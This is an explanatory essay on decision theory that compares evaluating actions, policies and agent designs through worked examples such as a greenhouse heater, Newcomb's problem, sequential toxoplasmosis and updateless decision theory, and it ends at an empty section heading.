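# Actions, policies and agent designs in decision theory, and whether Bayesian reasoning can ground a theory of agents

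## Actions, policies and agent designs as objects of evaluation

Decision theory is the study of how someone with given beliefs and preferences ought to choose. Mathematicians and economists, above all John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, gave it most of its modern form, and philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have since adopted it. The central rule is to maximise *expected utility*. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

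Decision theorists can evaluate a single act, a policy for acting in every situation that might come up, or the design of the whole person or machine that will act. In most everyday problems, all three evaluations lead to the same choice. They can lead to different choices when others can predict the agent, when the agent forgets, or when thinking takes time or effort, and decision theorists disagree about which evaluation should then count. A related dispute concerns Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent starts with a probability distribution, revises it in light of evidence and maximises expected utility. This approach works well for a gambler at a table, but it is much less clear whether it can support a general theory of agents.

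### A greenhouse with a heater

A greenhouse has a small electronic controller. Every evening a sensor registers the sky as clear or cloudy, and the controller then either runs the heater all night, which costs $20, or leaves it off. If there is a frost while the heater is off, it kills $100 worth of seedlings. Utility in this example is money.

Before the sensor registers anything, the probability of frost is 0.25. That is the *prior*: the probability distribution an agent holds before its observations. Suppose that the sky is clear before nine frosts in ten, and before only three frostless nights in ten. *Conditioning* on a clear sky means keeping only the possibilities in which the sky is clear and rescaling their probabilities so that they sum to one:

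P(frost | clear) = P(frost & clear) / P(clear) = 0.225 / 0.45 = 0.5

The same sum for a cloudy sky gives 0.025 / 0.55, or about 0.045.

An *action* is one choice made at one decision point, such as running the heater tonight. A *decision point* consists of the agent's beliefs, its preferences and the actions available at that moment. On a clear evening, these are a 50% chance of frost, the costs of heating and of frost damage, and the options of running the heater or leaving it off. Heating costs $20 and leaving the heater off costs an expected $50, so heating is the better action. On a cloudy evening, the expected loss with the heater off is only about $4.55, so leaving it off is better.

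A *policy* assigns an action (or a probability distribution over actions) to every history of observations the agent could have. For a single evening there are two possible readings and two actions, hence four policies. One can score them *ex ante*, before any observation:

| Policy | Expected result per night |
|---|---|
| Heat only when clear | −$11.50 |
| Always heat | −$20.00 |
| Never heat | −$25.00 |
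| Heat only when cloudy | −$33.50 |

The best policy takes the best action at each decision point. A policy's score is the sum of one term for each reading, and the action taken under one reading does not affect the term for the other, so the owner can maximise each term separately.

The *agent design* is the program and physical make-up that carry out a policy, including their limited time and memory and their vulnerability. Controllers with the same policy can differ in value. One that recalculates the probabilities every evening, using 50 cents of electricity, has a value of −$12.00 a night, while one that looks up a stored two-line table stays at about −$11.50. A third uses the same table but is mounted under a roof leak, so it may stop working by February.

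### Evidence, causes and Newcomb's problem

The heater has no effect on the weather, so the probability of frost is the same whatever the controller does. In many other choices, the probability of an outcome depends on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He mistakenly holds the chance of passing fixed when studying would raise it. Expected utility calculations must allow for this dependence, and the two main schools of decision theory disagree about what kind of dependence it is.

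*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. With S₁, S₂ and so on for the possible states of the world, exactly one of which obtains, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A & Sᵢ)

This gets the student to his books. But conditional probability measures evidence, and evidence need not follow influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss does nothing to the second. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. In David Lewis's version of 1981,

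EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · U(A & Kᵢ)

where each Kᵢ is a *dependency hypothesis*, a complete account of which of the agent's concerns his present acts can influence, and in what way. The weights P(Kᵢ) are the same for every option; the causal work happens inside the Kᵢ. An earlier version by Robert Stalnaker weighted outcomes by the probability of a conditional, "if A were performed, Sᵢ would obtain". That runs into trouble with chancy acts, since there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed had someone tossed it. The formulations agree wherever their background assumptions hold, as they do in the case that made the dispute famous.

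Robert Nozick published that case in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this. In this example, the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

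| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT treats the choice as evidence about the prediction:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

With these sums of money, EDT favours taking one box even if the predictor is much less accurate, as long as its accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

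CDT treats the contents of the opaque box as already settled. If p is the agent's credence that the million is there, taking only that box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is therefore worth 1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that anyone who leaves with a million could have left with a thousand more. Howard Sobel held that this is true even if the predictor is infallible. Ellery Eells tried to remove the conflict by arguing that EDT also recommends taking both boxes. If the agent's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction, an agent who already knows those beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from the choice. This argument works for some versions of the problem, but not if the 99% is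 the agent's own probability after all introspection is done, as the calculation above assumes.

Newcomb's problem requires only an inferior act that correlates with a good state without causing it, so it need not involve science fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins as a more realistic instance. Each twin does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet each can take his own cooperation as strong evidence that the other is cooperating too.

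The encyclopedia also describes a conciliatory reply. A causal theorist can grant that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose. Such a disposition is in effect a policy. Suppose that the agent settles on one *before* the prediction and will act on it, and that the predictor detects it 99% of the time. The disposition now causes the prediction, so CDT gives 990,000 for the one-boxing disposition and 11,000 for the two-boxing one, the same figures that evidential decision theory gives. With the same payoffs and predictor, CDT therefore favours one-boxing when its formula is applied to dispositions and two-boxing when it is applied to acts.

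### Wyeth's three levels

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, classifies theories by what they evaluate in his essay sequence *Meta-theory of rationality*. An *action theory* is about choosing the best action. A *policy theory* is about choosing the best decision-making policy when the environment "may directly read your policy", as he writes in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*. An *agent theory* is about the best way to physically build an agent, taking into account limits on its computing power.

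When the environment can read a policy, the best policy can include an action that looks like a waste of money when it is carried out. Suppose that a neighbour shares a glass wall with the greenhouse owner and would like the heat on cloudy nights as well. He can inspect the controller's table, and he pays the owner $10 a night in advance if it lists "heat" for both readings. Always heating now comes to −$10.00 a night, which beats −$11.50. Yet on a cloudy evening, after the neighbour has paid, running the heater costs $20, while leaving it off costs an expected $4.55.

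Wyeth pictures the levels as rungs of a ladder, with the most simplified at the top, and each step down drops an assumption. Action theory assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions. Policy theory lets the world respond to the agent's policy too, but not to the machinery that implements it. Agent theory also lets the world affect that machinery, so an agent can choose badly because it has been poisoned, is short of sleep or has been hit on the head by an anvil.

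| Level | What the world can respond to | Theories Wyeth places there |
|---|---|---|
| Action theory | The agent's actions | CDT and, loosely, EDT; AIXI |
| Policy theory | The actions and the policy | FDT, UDT |
| Agent theory | Anything about the agent, hardware included | Bounded optimality, theories of embedded agency |

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected reward over a simplicity-weighted mixture of computable environments. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed or predicted. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior and follows it whatever it then observes. Bounded optimality, which Wyeth takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, means running the best program for a particular machine.

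The boundaries between these levels are not sharp. Wyeth first filed EDT under policy theory and later moved it, loosely, to action theory. EDT is hard to place partly because it extends to sequences of choices in two ways, one closer to each level. He also treats Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's formal model, *space-time embedded intelligence*, as spanning the policy and agent levels, because its several versions progressively reduce the separation between agent and world. In the most extreme version, the agent is just a set of bits on a computer's tape, and the task is to find the best way to set them.

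The details of the environment can move a problem from one rung to another. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor works by simulating the agent. The agent then cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation, and Wyeth puts the chance of each at about a half. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the million to appear. A causal theorist who cares about the original's winnings can therefore weigh an expected gain of $500,000 against an expected loss of $500, and take one box without evidential reasoning. This argument fails if the predictor instead reads the choice directly from the agent's neurons.

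Wyeth tends to favour action theory for its usefulness. Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, rests on action theory and has many working applications, whereas he knows of none for any policy theory. He is fairly convinced that FDT is correct within its domain, but he thinks it outperforms CDT only in a very narrow domain unless the agents are simple programs that someone can copy exactly. He is even less optimistic about agent theory. The best program for one computer may not run on another, and the best thing to build may not even be intelligent. If a flood is coming, for example, it might be a boat. These judgements concern which theories will lead to working algorithms, so someone could accept them all and still think that policy or agent theory better explains which choice is rational.

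### Agents outside and inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what lies at the bottom of the ladder. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, so he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

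Emmy is in hers. She has no function to feed actions into, only an environment that contains her, and which action she takes is one more fact about that environment. Since she will take only one of them, it is hard to say what it means for that one to be better than the rest. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei *dualistic* and agents like Emmy *embedded*. An embedded agent

- has no well-defined input and output channels;
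- is smaller than its environment;
- can reason about itself and improve itself;
- consists of the same sort of parts as everything around it.

They warn against treating these as four separate conditions. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and then the agent's choice no longer enters the world through a well-defined channel. This happens in both Newcomb's problem and the twins' dilemma. AIXI, by contrast, is fully dualistic. It considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable, so no environment it considers could contain it.

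Action theory is roughly the theory of Alexei. Agent theory would be the theory of Emmy, but no one has such a theory. Policy theory falls awkwardly between the two. Wyeth himself asks why an environment should have access to an agent's policy but not to the program behind it. There is no obvious general answer, though it is easy to find particular cases, such as a neighbour who reads the settings or a spouse who knows one's character.

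The ladder also conflates the kind of dependence that counts, on which CDT and EDT differ, with the object being scored, which may be an act, a policy or a design. In either formula, A can stand for a policy or a design, and the calculation with dispositions used CDT this way. Calling CDT an action theory therefore describes how people normally use it, not a restriction in its formula. Wyeth, who credits the point to Demski, accepts that theories also simplify in ways his levels don't capture. The levels are most useful as a record of what each theory assumes the rest of the world cannot observe about the agent.

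Wyeth also distinguishes theories by their purpose, adapting the neuroscientist David Marr's account of how to understand an information-processing device. An *optimal standard* describes the best performance as seen from outside, as the perfect strategy for chess does, even though nobody could write that strategy down. A *core engine* is whatever fundamentally drives an agent's thinking. *Convergent algorithms* are methods that sufficiently general agents tend to discover and adopt. Bayesian updating could be any of these. Wyeth regards it as a correct standard for at least some inference problems and suspects that it is also the human brain's core engine, but he concedes that brains may only have learned to approximate it because it works. He would place FDT among the methods a capable agent might invent when circumstances called for it.

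Two questions remain. The first is how to judge a case where a policy is best but one of the actions it contains is not, as on the cloudy evening when the neighbour has already paid. One of the two verdicts may be mistaken, or both may be right, one as advice to whoever stands at the switch and the other as advice to whoever writes the table. The second question is whether a prior, conditioning and expected utility can serve at every level. Alexei can reason in the standard Bayesian way, starting with all possible games and ruling out those his observations contradict. Emmy is smaller than her world and cannot store even one complete and correct hypothesis about it, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she will have to reason in some other way.

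## When choosing step by step matches choosing a plan in advance

Before the neighbour came along, the greenhouse owner could find the best policy by choosing the best action for each reading separately. To see when this works in general, let π(o) be the action that policy π assigns to observation o. The policy's expected utility is normally

EU(π) = Σₒ P(o) · EU(π(o) | o)

where EU(a | o) is the expected utility of action a after conditioning on o. For the policy of heating only when the sky is clear, this gives

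0.45 × (−20) + 0.55 × (−4.55) = −9.00 − 2.50 = −11.50

Changing the clear entry to "off" turns the first term into 0.45 × (−50) = −22.50 and doesn't change the second. The mistake costs $30 on a clear evening and $13.50 ex ante. The weight P(o) shrinks the difference but cannot reverse it, so an agent that picks the best action after each observation also maximises the sum.

This reasoning requires that neither the probability of an observation nor the payoff that follows it depend on what the policy would do after some other observation. Under these conditions, choosing the best action after every observation guarantees an optimal policy. The converse holds only for observations with positive probability. An observation with probability zero has no weight in the sum, so a policy can be optimal ex ante and still prescribe a terrible action after it.

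Without a sensor, the owner has to do the same thing on clear and cloudy nights, and the best they can manage is −$20.00, so the sensor is worth up to $8.50 a night. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, an agent who conditions on evidence and maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on the decision (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*).

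### Working backwards

Longer plans are harder because an early action can change what is possible later. Suppose the greenhouse has fuel for one night of heating and the next delivery is two days away. Tonight's probabilities are as before. Tomorrow the chance of frost is 0.5 whatever the sky looks like, and if the seedlings die tonight, frost tomorrow causes no further loss.

The owner can start with tomorrow. If the seedlings are alive and there is fuel, heating costs $20 and leaving the heater off costs an expected $50, so this situation is worth −$20. With live seedlings and no fuel, it is worth −$50. With dead seedlings, there is nothing more to lose. These values can now go into tonight's calculation, for a clear sky:

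Heat tonight: −20 − 50 = −70

Leave it off: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−20) = −60

On a clear first night, heating is the better action for that night alone, but the owner should still save the fuel. The case for saving it is even stronger on a cloudy night, when saving is worth −$23.64 and heating is worth −$70. The whole policy is worth −$40.00, and changing it to heat on a clear first night would lower that to −$44.50.

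This method is *backward induction*. In general, if h is the history so far, e the next observation and u(e) its utility,

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ P(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(hae)]

with V equal to zero once the last step is over. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, sets out the same recursion for a tree of choices and chance events. An end point has the expected utility of its consequence, a chance event has the average value of its branches, and a decision point has the value of its best branch. The proof that this finds the best plan is short. At an end point there is nothing to choose. If the values one step ahead are already the highest the agent can achieve, then moving to the highest of them is the best the agent can do now, and so on back to the start. Hammond requires every state to have positive probability, which removes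 the asymmetry about observations that cannot occur.

If we ignore the pointless option of heating dead seedlings, the fuel problem has four decision points with two actions each, so there are sixteen policies. Backward induction finds the best one with four comparisons. With twenty such decision points, there would be over a million policies, but backward induction would need only twenty comparisons.

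Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, argues that classical decision theory is incompatible with simply comparing plans by expected value, and that anyone defending this practice must first show where the classical theory goes wrong. But when a plan's value splits into terms as above, choosing step by step and choosing a plan in advance recommend the same actions. They can conflict only if one of the assumptions fails.

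### What can break the match

When a predictor reads the policy, the choices at different decision points are no longer independent. The neighbour pays $10 on clear nights only if the table also lists "heat" for cloudy ones, so the owner cannot fill in the two lines separately. Forgetting also links choices, because an agent who cannot tell two decision points apart has to act the same way at both.

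The oldest example of a mismatch involves changed preferences. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and sail home, and he can either have his crew tie him to the mast or sail past unrestrained. By his present preferences, the best plan is to sail unrestrained and keep going, but he knows that once he hears the singing he will want to stay on the island for good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a naive chooser, who sets off on the best plan as if every path through the decision tree were open, from a sophisticated one, who predicts the later choice and works back from it. The sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied up. He uses backward induction correctly, but he ends up with his second-best plan because he applies his later preferences at the later decision point. Ulysses faces no uncertainty, and the encyclopedia's *Dynamic Choice* entry notes that some preferences can lead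 people to a series of choices that serves their larger concerns very badly even when they know the consequences of each option.

Hammond defines an agent's behaviour so that plan and conduct cannot differ. In his framework, an agent at a decision point does whatever they would choose if the tree began there, regardless of earlier intentions. This makes the agent consistent, but Ulysses still cannot carry out the plan he likes best.

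Even when preferences don't change, choosing step by step can also depart from a plan made in advance. The sum assumes that an outcome contributes the same amount whatever would have happened otherwise, and many people's choices violate this in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first version, they can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second version is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. When choosing before the draw, people tend to take the $2,400 option in the first version and the gamble in the second. If they instead choose after learning that their ticket is 34 or lower, they face the same choice in both versions, between $2,400 and 33 chances in 34 of $2,500. If they care only about the money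 still at stake, they will choose the same way in both and depart from one of their two plans.

The agent also needs a single probability distribution. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, consider an agent who must predict whether Y is 0 or 1 and loses one unit for a wrong answer. The agent knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and will first observe another variable, X, but does not know how X and Y are related. The agent chooses the option with the lowest worst-case expected loss. Before observing X, the best rule is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be, with an expected loss of 1/3. Once X is observed, whatever its value, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, and the best choice is to toss a coin, with an expected loss of 1/2. The agent knows in advance that they will change their mind. Grünwald and Halpern trace this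 to two different games against an imaginary bookie, who selects the distribution before X is known in one game and afterwards in the other. If there is only one distribution, the bookie has nothing to select, so the inconsistency cannot arise.

Finally, backward induction assumes that the agent will carry out the later actions. The owner saves fuel tonight because the controller will use it tomorrow. If the controller has a probability r of breaking down before then, leaving the heater off on a clear night is worth −60 − 15r, so the owner should heat tonight if r exceeds two thirds. The calculation still works, but tomorrow's action is now a chance event rather than a choice.

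A plan can also go wrong because the planner's model was too small. Hammond describes how Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, lost a game to the program Deep Fritz in 2006. At move 29 he worked out a line that ended with a particular queen move. At move 34 he played it, overlooking that it allowed checkmate on the next move. Kramnik said that he recalculated after every move and could not explain the blunder. On Hammond's reading, he had become fixed on the old plan and failed to update his picture of the game. Players who cannot analyse the whole tree do better if they build a richer model at each move instead of following the one they started with.

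### One causal extension and two evidential ones

The recursion above used P(e | h, a), the probability of an observation given the history and the action. Its meaning is undisputed as long as the agent's actions are evidence only about things they cause. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) study the case where actions are also evidence about things they don't cause. In their model, the environment has a hidden state s, such as an infection or the contents of a box, that may influence both what the agent observes and how it acts. The agent has a probability distribution over the hidden state, its observations and its actions, including future ones.

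Each theory defines the value of the next action a under a policy π by recursion over the observations e that may follow. Here h′ is the history after a and e are added, and π₊ is the part of π that governs later actions.

Action-evidential: V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(h′, π(h′))]

Policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a, π₊) · [u(e) + V(h′, π(h′))]

Causal: V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, do(a)) · [u(e) + V(h′, π(h′))]

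The term do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention that sets the action to a and cuts the links from whatever would normally have influenced it. All three theories recommend a policy that chooses, at every history, the action with the highest value there. Everitt and colleagues also give the agent a fixed last step, because an agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead may revise its plans as each new step comes within that range.

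The theories differ in what they count as evidence about s. All three count past actions. For example, even a causal agent who has just done something typical of infected people will now think an infection more likely. When evaluating the next action a, however, a causal agent uses P(s | h), an action-evidential agent uses P(s | h, a), and a policy-evidential agent uses P(s | h, a, π₊). EDT has two extensions because an agent who treats their own conduct as evidence can naturally include either just the next action or the whole remaining policy, which are the same when only one step is left.

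CDT offers no such choice. If an agent sets a later action by intervention, that action carries no news about the hidden state, and it comes too late to affect the next observation. Everitt and colleagues prove that

P(e | h, do(a), do(π₊)) = P(e | h, do(a))

The left-hand side sums over everything that might happen after e. The probabilities of those later observations add up to one whatever actions the policy prescribes, so they drop out.

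The proof depends on defining a policy as a list of actions that the agent will take one at a time. A predictor cannot detect the list itself. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier calculation, in which CDT favoured a disposition to take one box because the disposition caused the prediction. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines them $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent who starts with even odds on the million signs, because they value signing at $700,000 and not signing at $501,000.

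### The kitten and the doctor

The two evidential theories lead to different choices in a problem that Everitt and colleagues call *Sequential Toxoplasmosis*. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and eventually makes them ill. The agent has it with probability 0.5 and can first see a doctor, who removes any parasite. If the agent skips the doctor, it always meets a kitten if healthy. If infected, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill at once. Seeing the doctor lowers utility by 4, illness lowers it by 10 whenever it occurs, and petting the kitten raises it by 1. In the agent's model, infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Both groups see the doctor with probability 0.5, so that decision is not evidence about whether the agent is infected.

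The analysis starts with the last step, where an agent who has skipped the doctor and met a kitten has a 1/6 chance of being infected. Petting the kitten doesn't affect whether the agent is infected, so a causal agent pets it and values the situation at −10/6 + 1, or about −0.67. For an evidential agent, petting raises the probability of infection to 4/9 and refraining lowers it to 1/21. Petting is then worth −3.44 and refraining −0.48, so the evidential agent doesn't pet the kitten.

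One step earlier, seeing the doctor is worth −4 on every theory. Skipping the doctor has a different value on each.

| Theory | With the kitten | Probability of falling ill at once | Value of skipping the doctor | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pet | 0.40 | −4.40 | See the doctor |
| Action-evidential | Do not pet | 0.40 | −4.29 | See the doctor |
| Policy-evidential | Do not pet | 0.32 | −3.55 | Skip the doctor |

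Everitt and colleagues calculate the two evidential values but report only the choices of the causal agent. The causal value can be calculated from their formula. Before any kitten appears, the policy-evidential agent treats "I would not pet a kitten" as a sign of good health, and it finds the doctor too expensive.

The action-evidential value of −4.29 is odd, since it corresponds to a 43% chance of illness. An agent who skips the doctor falls ill exactly when they are infected, which has a probability of 0.5, and skipping the doctor is no evidence either way. Without any petting, the expected utility should therefore be −5. The values differ because the second step conditions on not petting and the first step does not, so the recursion never evaluates the plan by a single probability distribution. The policy-evidential recursion does use a single distribution. Its probabilities multiply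 to give the probability of the whole course of events given the policy, which is what ordinary one-shot EDT would use if the entire policy were a single act.

The policy-evidential recommendation is fragile, however. The formula considers only the actions an agent actually takes, and an agent who falls ill at once never gets the chance to leave a kitten alone. In the formal version such an agent still has a second, idle action to take, with a probability of one half for each option. Conditioning on the policy therefore halves the weight of immediate illness:

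| Course of events without the doctor | Probability | Chance that the second action fits the policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, ill at once | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Infected, meets kitten | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Healthy, meets kitten | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The probability of falling ill at once is then 0.20/0.62, or 0.32. Without the meaningless idle choice, it rises to 0.40/0.82, or 0.49. Skipping the doctor is now worth about −5.1, so the policy-evidential agent should make an appointment after all.

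In the informal story, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent who updates on what they *would* do if they met a kitten, which supports a different calculation. If that is a fact about the agent whether or not a kitten turns up, with the same probabilities of 0.2 for infected agents and 0.8 for healthy ones, then someone who would not pet has a 0.2 chance of infection. Skipping the doctor is then worth −2, and no idle action matters. There is a good case that evidence from a whole policy can change the first decision, but the published formula does not quite capture the evidence the story describes.

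### Where this leaves EDT on Wyeth's ladder

Wyeth describes EDT as sometimes an action theory and sometimes a policy theory. That description fits what each sequential version of EDT uses as evidence, but it fits less well with what each version lets the agent do, as another example in the paper shows.

In *Newcomb with Looking*, the predictor is as accurate as before, but the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The policy-evidential formula gives the same value, $990,000, to taking only the opaque box after looking and to taking only the opaque box without looking. But an agent who has looked and seen the million values taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box at $1,000,000, so it takes both. The policy of looking and then taking one box therefore fails the requirement that every action be best when the agent takes it. Both kinds of evidential agent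 decline to look. They turn down free evidence, contrary to Good's theorem, because looking would destroy the evidential link between taking only the opaque box and finding it full.

The policy-evidential agent thus scores whole policies but chooses step by step, conditioning on each observation as it arrives. A full policy theory would rank policies before any observation and require the agent to follow the best one, even when the agent can see the million. On the ladder, the policy-evidential agent therefore follows an action theory with an unusual view of what counts as evidence. The action-evidential version also fits awkwardly, because it recommends taking one box in the original problem, whereas Wyeth's action theories are supposed to ignore everything about the agent except the effects of its actions. His later decision to classify EDT only loosely as an action theory is about right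 for both versions.

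## Choosing a policy before the observations arrive

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) makes the ex ante ranking of policies binding on the agent. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed the idea on the web forum LessWrong, and Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an online reference article, also credits Vladimir Nesov. The procedure has three steps:

1. List every policy.
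2. For each policy, use the prior to work out how likely every course of events would be if the agent had that policy, and average the utilities.
3. Adopt the policy with the highest average. When an observation arrives, do what the policy prescribes for it.

The observation tells the agent which line of the policy to read. It does not change the scores.

Choosing a policy in advance often leads to the same actions as conditioning on each observation. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The best policy is to give the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, such as 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. An agent that conditioned on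 each draw would give the same numbers, though this one follows its policy without ever revising a probability.

The two methods can recommend different actions when what the agent would do after one observation affects the payoff after another observation, or the probability of that other observation. Two standard problems illustrate one case each.

### A coin toss and a full box

The first is Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this and has just seen the coin land tails. With a perfect predictor, the two policies have these values ex ante:

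Pay on tails: 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = 4,950

Refuse on tails: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

A UDT agent therefore hands over the $100. An *updateful* agent conditions on the observation before evaluating its options, so it has already ruled out heads. It compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses, whether it uses CDT or EDT. The probabilities of heads and tails are fixed here, but the payoff after heads depends on what the policy says to do after tails.

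The predictor doesn't have to be very good. If it is right with probability q, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q exceeds 0.505. It matters much more that the coin toss is honest. In the philosophy thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett considers a swindler who keeps tossing until the coin lands tails and then asks for the money. A policy of paying the swindler always loses money, so an agent who knows about the trick should refuse.

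In *transparent Newcomb*, the agent can see into both boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one full. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the four policies compare as follows:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected winnings |
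|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Take both | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | 0.01 | $10,010 |

A UDT agent adopts the first policy and, when it sees the million, leaves the $1,000. An updateful agent that sees the million compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. It also takes both if the large box is empty, so in effect it follows the third policy. In this problem, the agent's action determines the payoff after each observation, but the action its policy assigns to a full box also affects how likely the agent is to see a full box.

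Whether the fourth policy is consistent with the problem depends on how the predictor's rule is worded. In some versions, the predictor fills the large box if it predicts that the agent will leave the small one, but the rule doesn't specify what the agent will have seen. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) explain in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that any such prediction about an agent with the fourth policy would be false, because the agent would take both boxes if the large one was full and leave the small one if it was empty. No predictor could be 99% accurate about this agent, which contradicts the description of the problem. The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids the contradiction by forbidding such policies. If the prediction concerns only the agent's response to a full box, the fourth policy is a bad one but doesn't need to be forbidden.

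### From separate outputs to whole policies

Dai's original version, now known as UDT 1.0, did not list policies. When the agent's program receives an input, it considers each output it could return, works out what would follow if it returned that output to that input wherever it runs, and picks the best by the prior. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for returning output Y on input X:

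EU(X, Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

Dai represented the possible worlds the agent cares about as computer programs. E is a complete history of all these worlds, and U(E) is the utility of that history. M, which Dai called a *mathematical intuition*, gives the probability that events would follow history E if the agent's program returned Y on input X. Dai left open how M would work. UDT 1.0 already pays in counterfactual mugging, because it counts the effect of the answer "pay" under both outcomes of the coin flip.

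In 2010 Dai found an apparent counterexample to his assumption that choosing the best output for each input gives the best overall policy. An experimenter runs two copies of the same program, giving one the input "1" and the other the input "2". Each must answer A or B without communicating with the other. They get $10 each if their answers differ and nothing if they match, and each copy's goal is to maximize the total.

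| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Under UDT 1.0, copy 1's comparison of A with B depends on what copy 2 will do. If copy 1 assumes that identical programs give identical answers, both options are worth nothing. If it thinks copy 2 is equally likely to give either answer, both are worth $10. Either way, both copies face a tie. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both answer A and get nothing. A programmer could design M so that copy 1 predicts that copy 2 will answer B, and copy 2 predicts that copy 1 will answer A. Both would then answer correctly, but only because the programmer had already solved the problem.

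Dai's fix, UDT 1.1, scores entire functions f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent finds the function with the highest score and returns the output that function assigns to the agent's input. In the example, two functions tie at $20. Both copies go through the same list with the same tie-breaking rule, so both choose "A for 1, B for 2". Copy 1 then answers A and copy 2 answers B.

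Choosing each line of a policy separately can fail even without ties. Suppose the copies get $20 in total if both answer A, $10 if both answer B, and nothing if they differ. Changing one line of the policy "always B" reduces the total from $10 to nothing, so each line is the best response to the other. But "always A" would get them $20. *UDT1.01*, an essay from 2024, compares an agent in different situations to players on a team, who can share a goal and still get stuck in an inferior equilibrium unless someone chooses all their moves together.

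Choosing all the moves together takes a lot of computation. With two possible observations and two actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 histories after which the agent must act, and so 2^1023 policies, a number with 308 digits. If the environment can respond to the whole policy, backward induction no longer applies, and no other shortcut always works. *UDT1.01* points out that for any policy, there is an environment that gives a good outcome to that policy and a terrible one to every other.

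### If a fixed function returned something else

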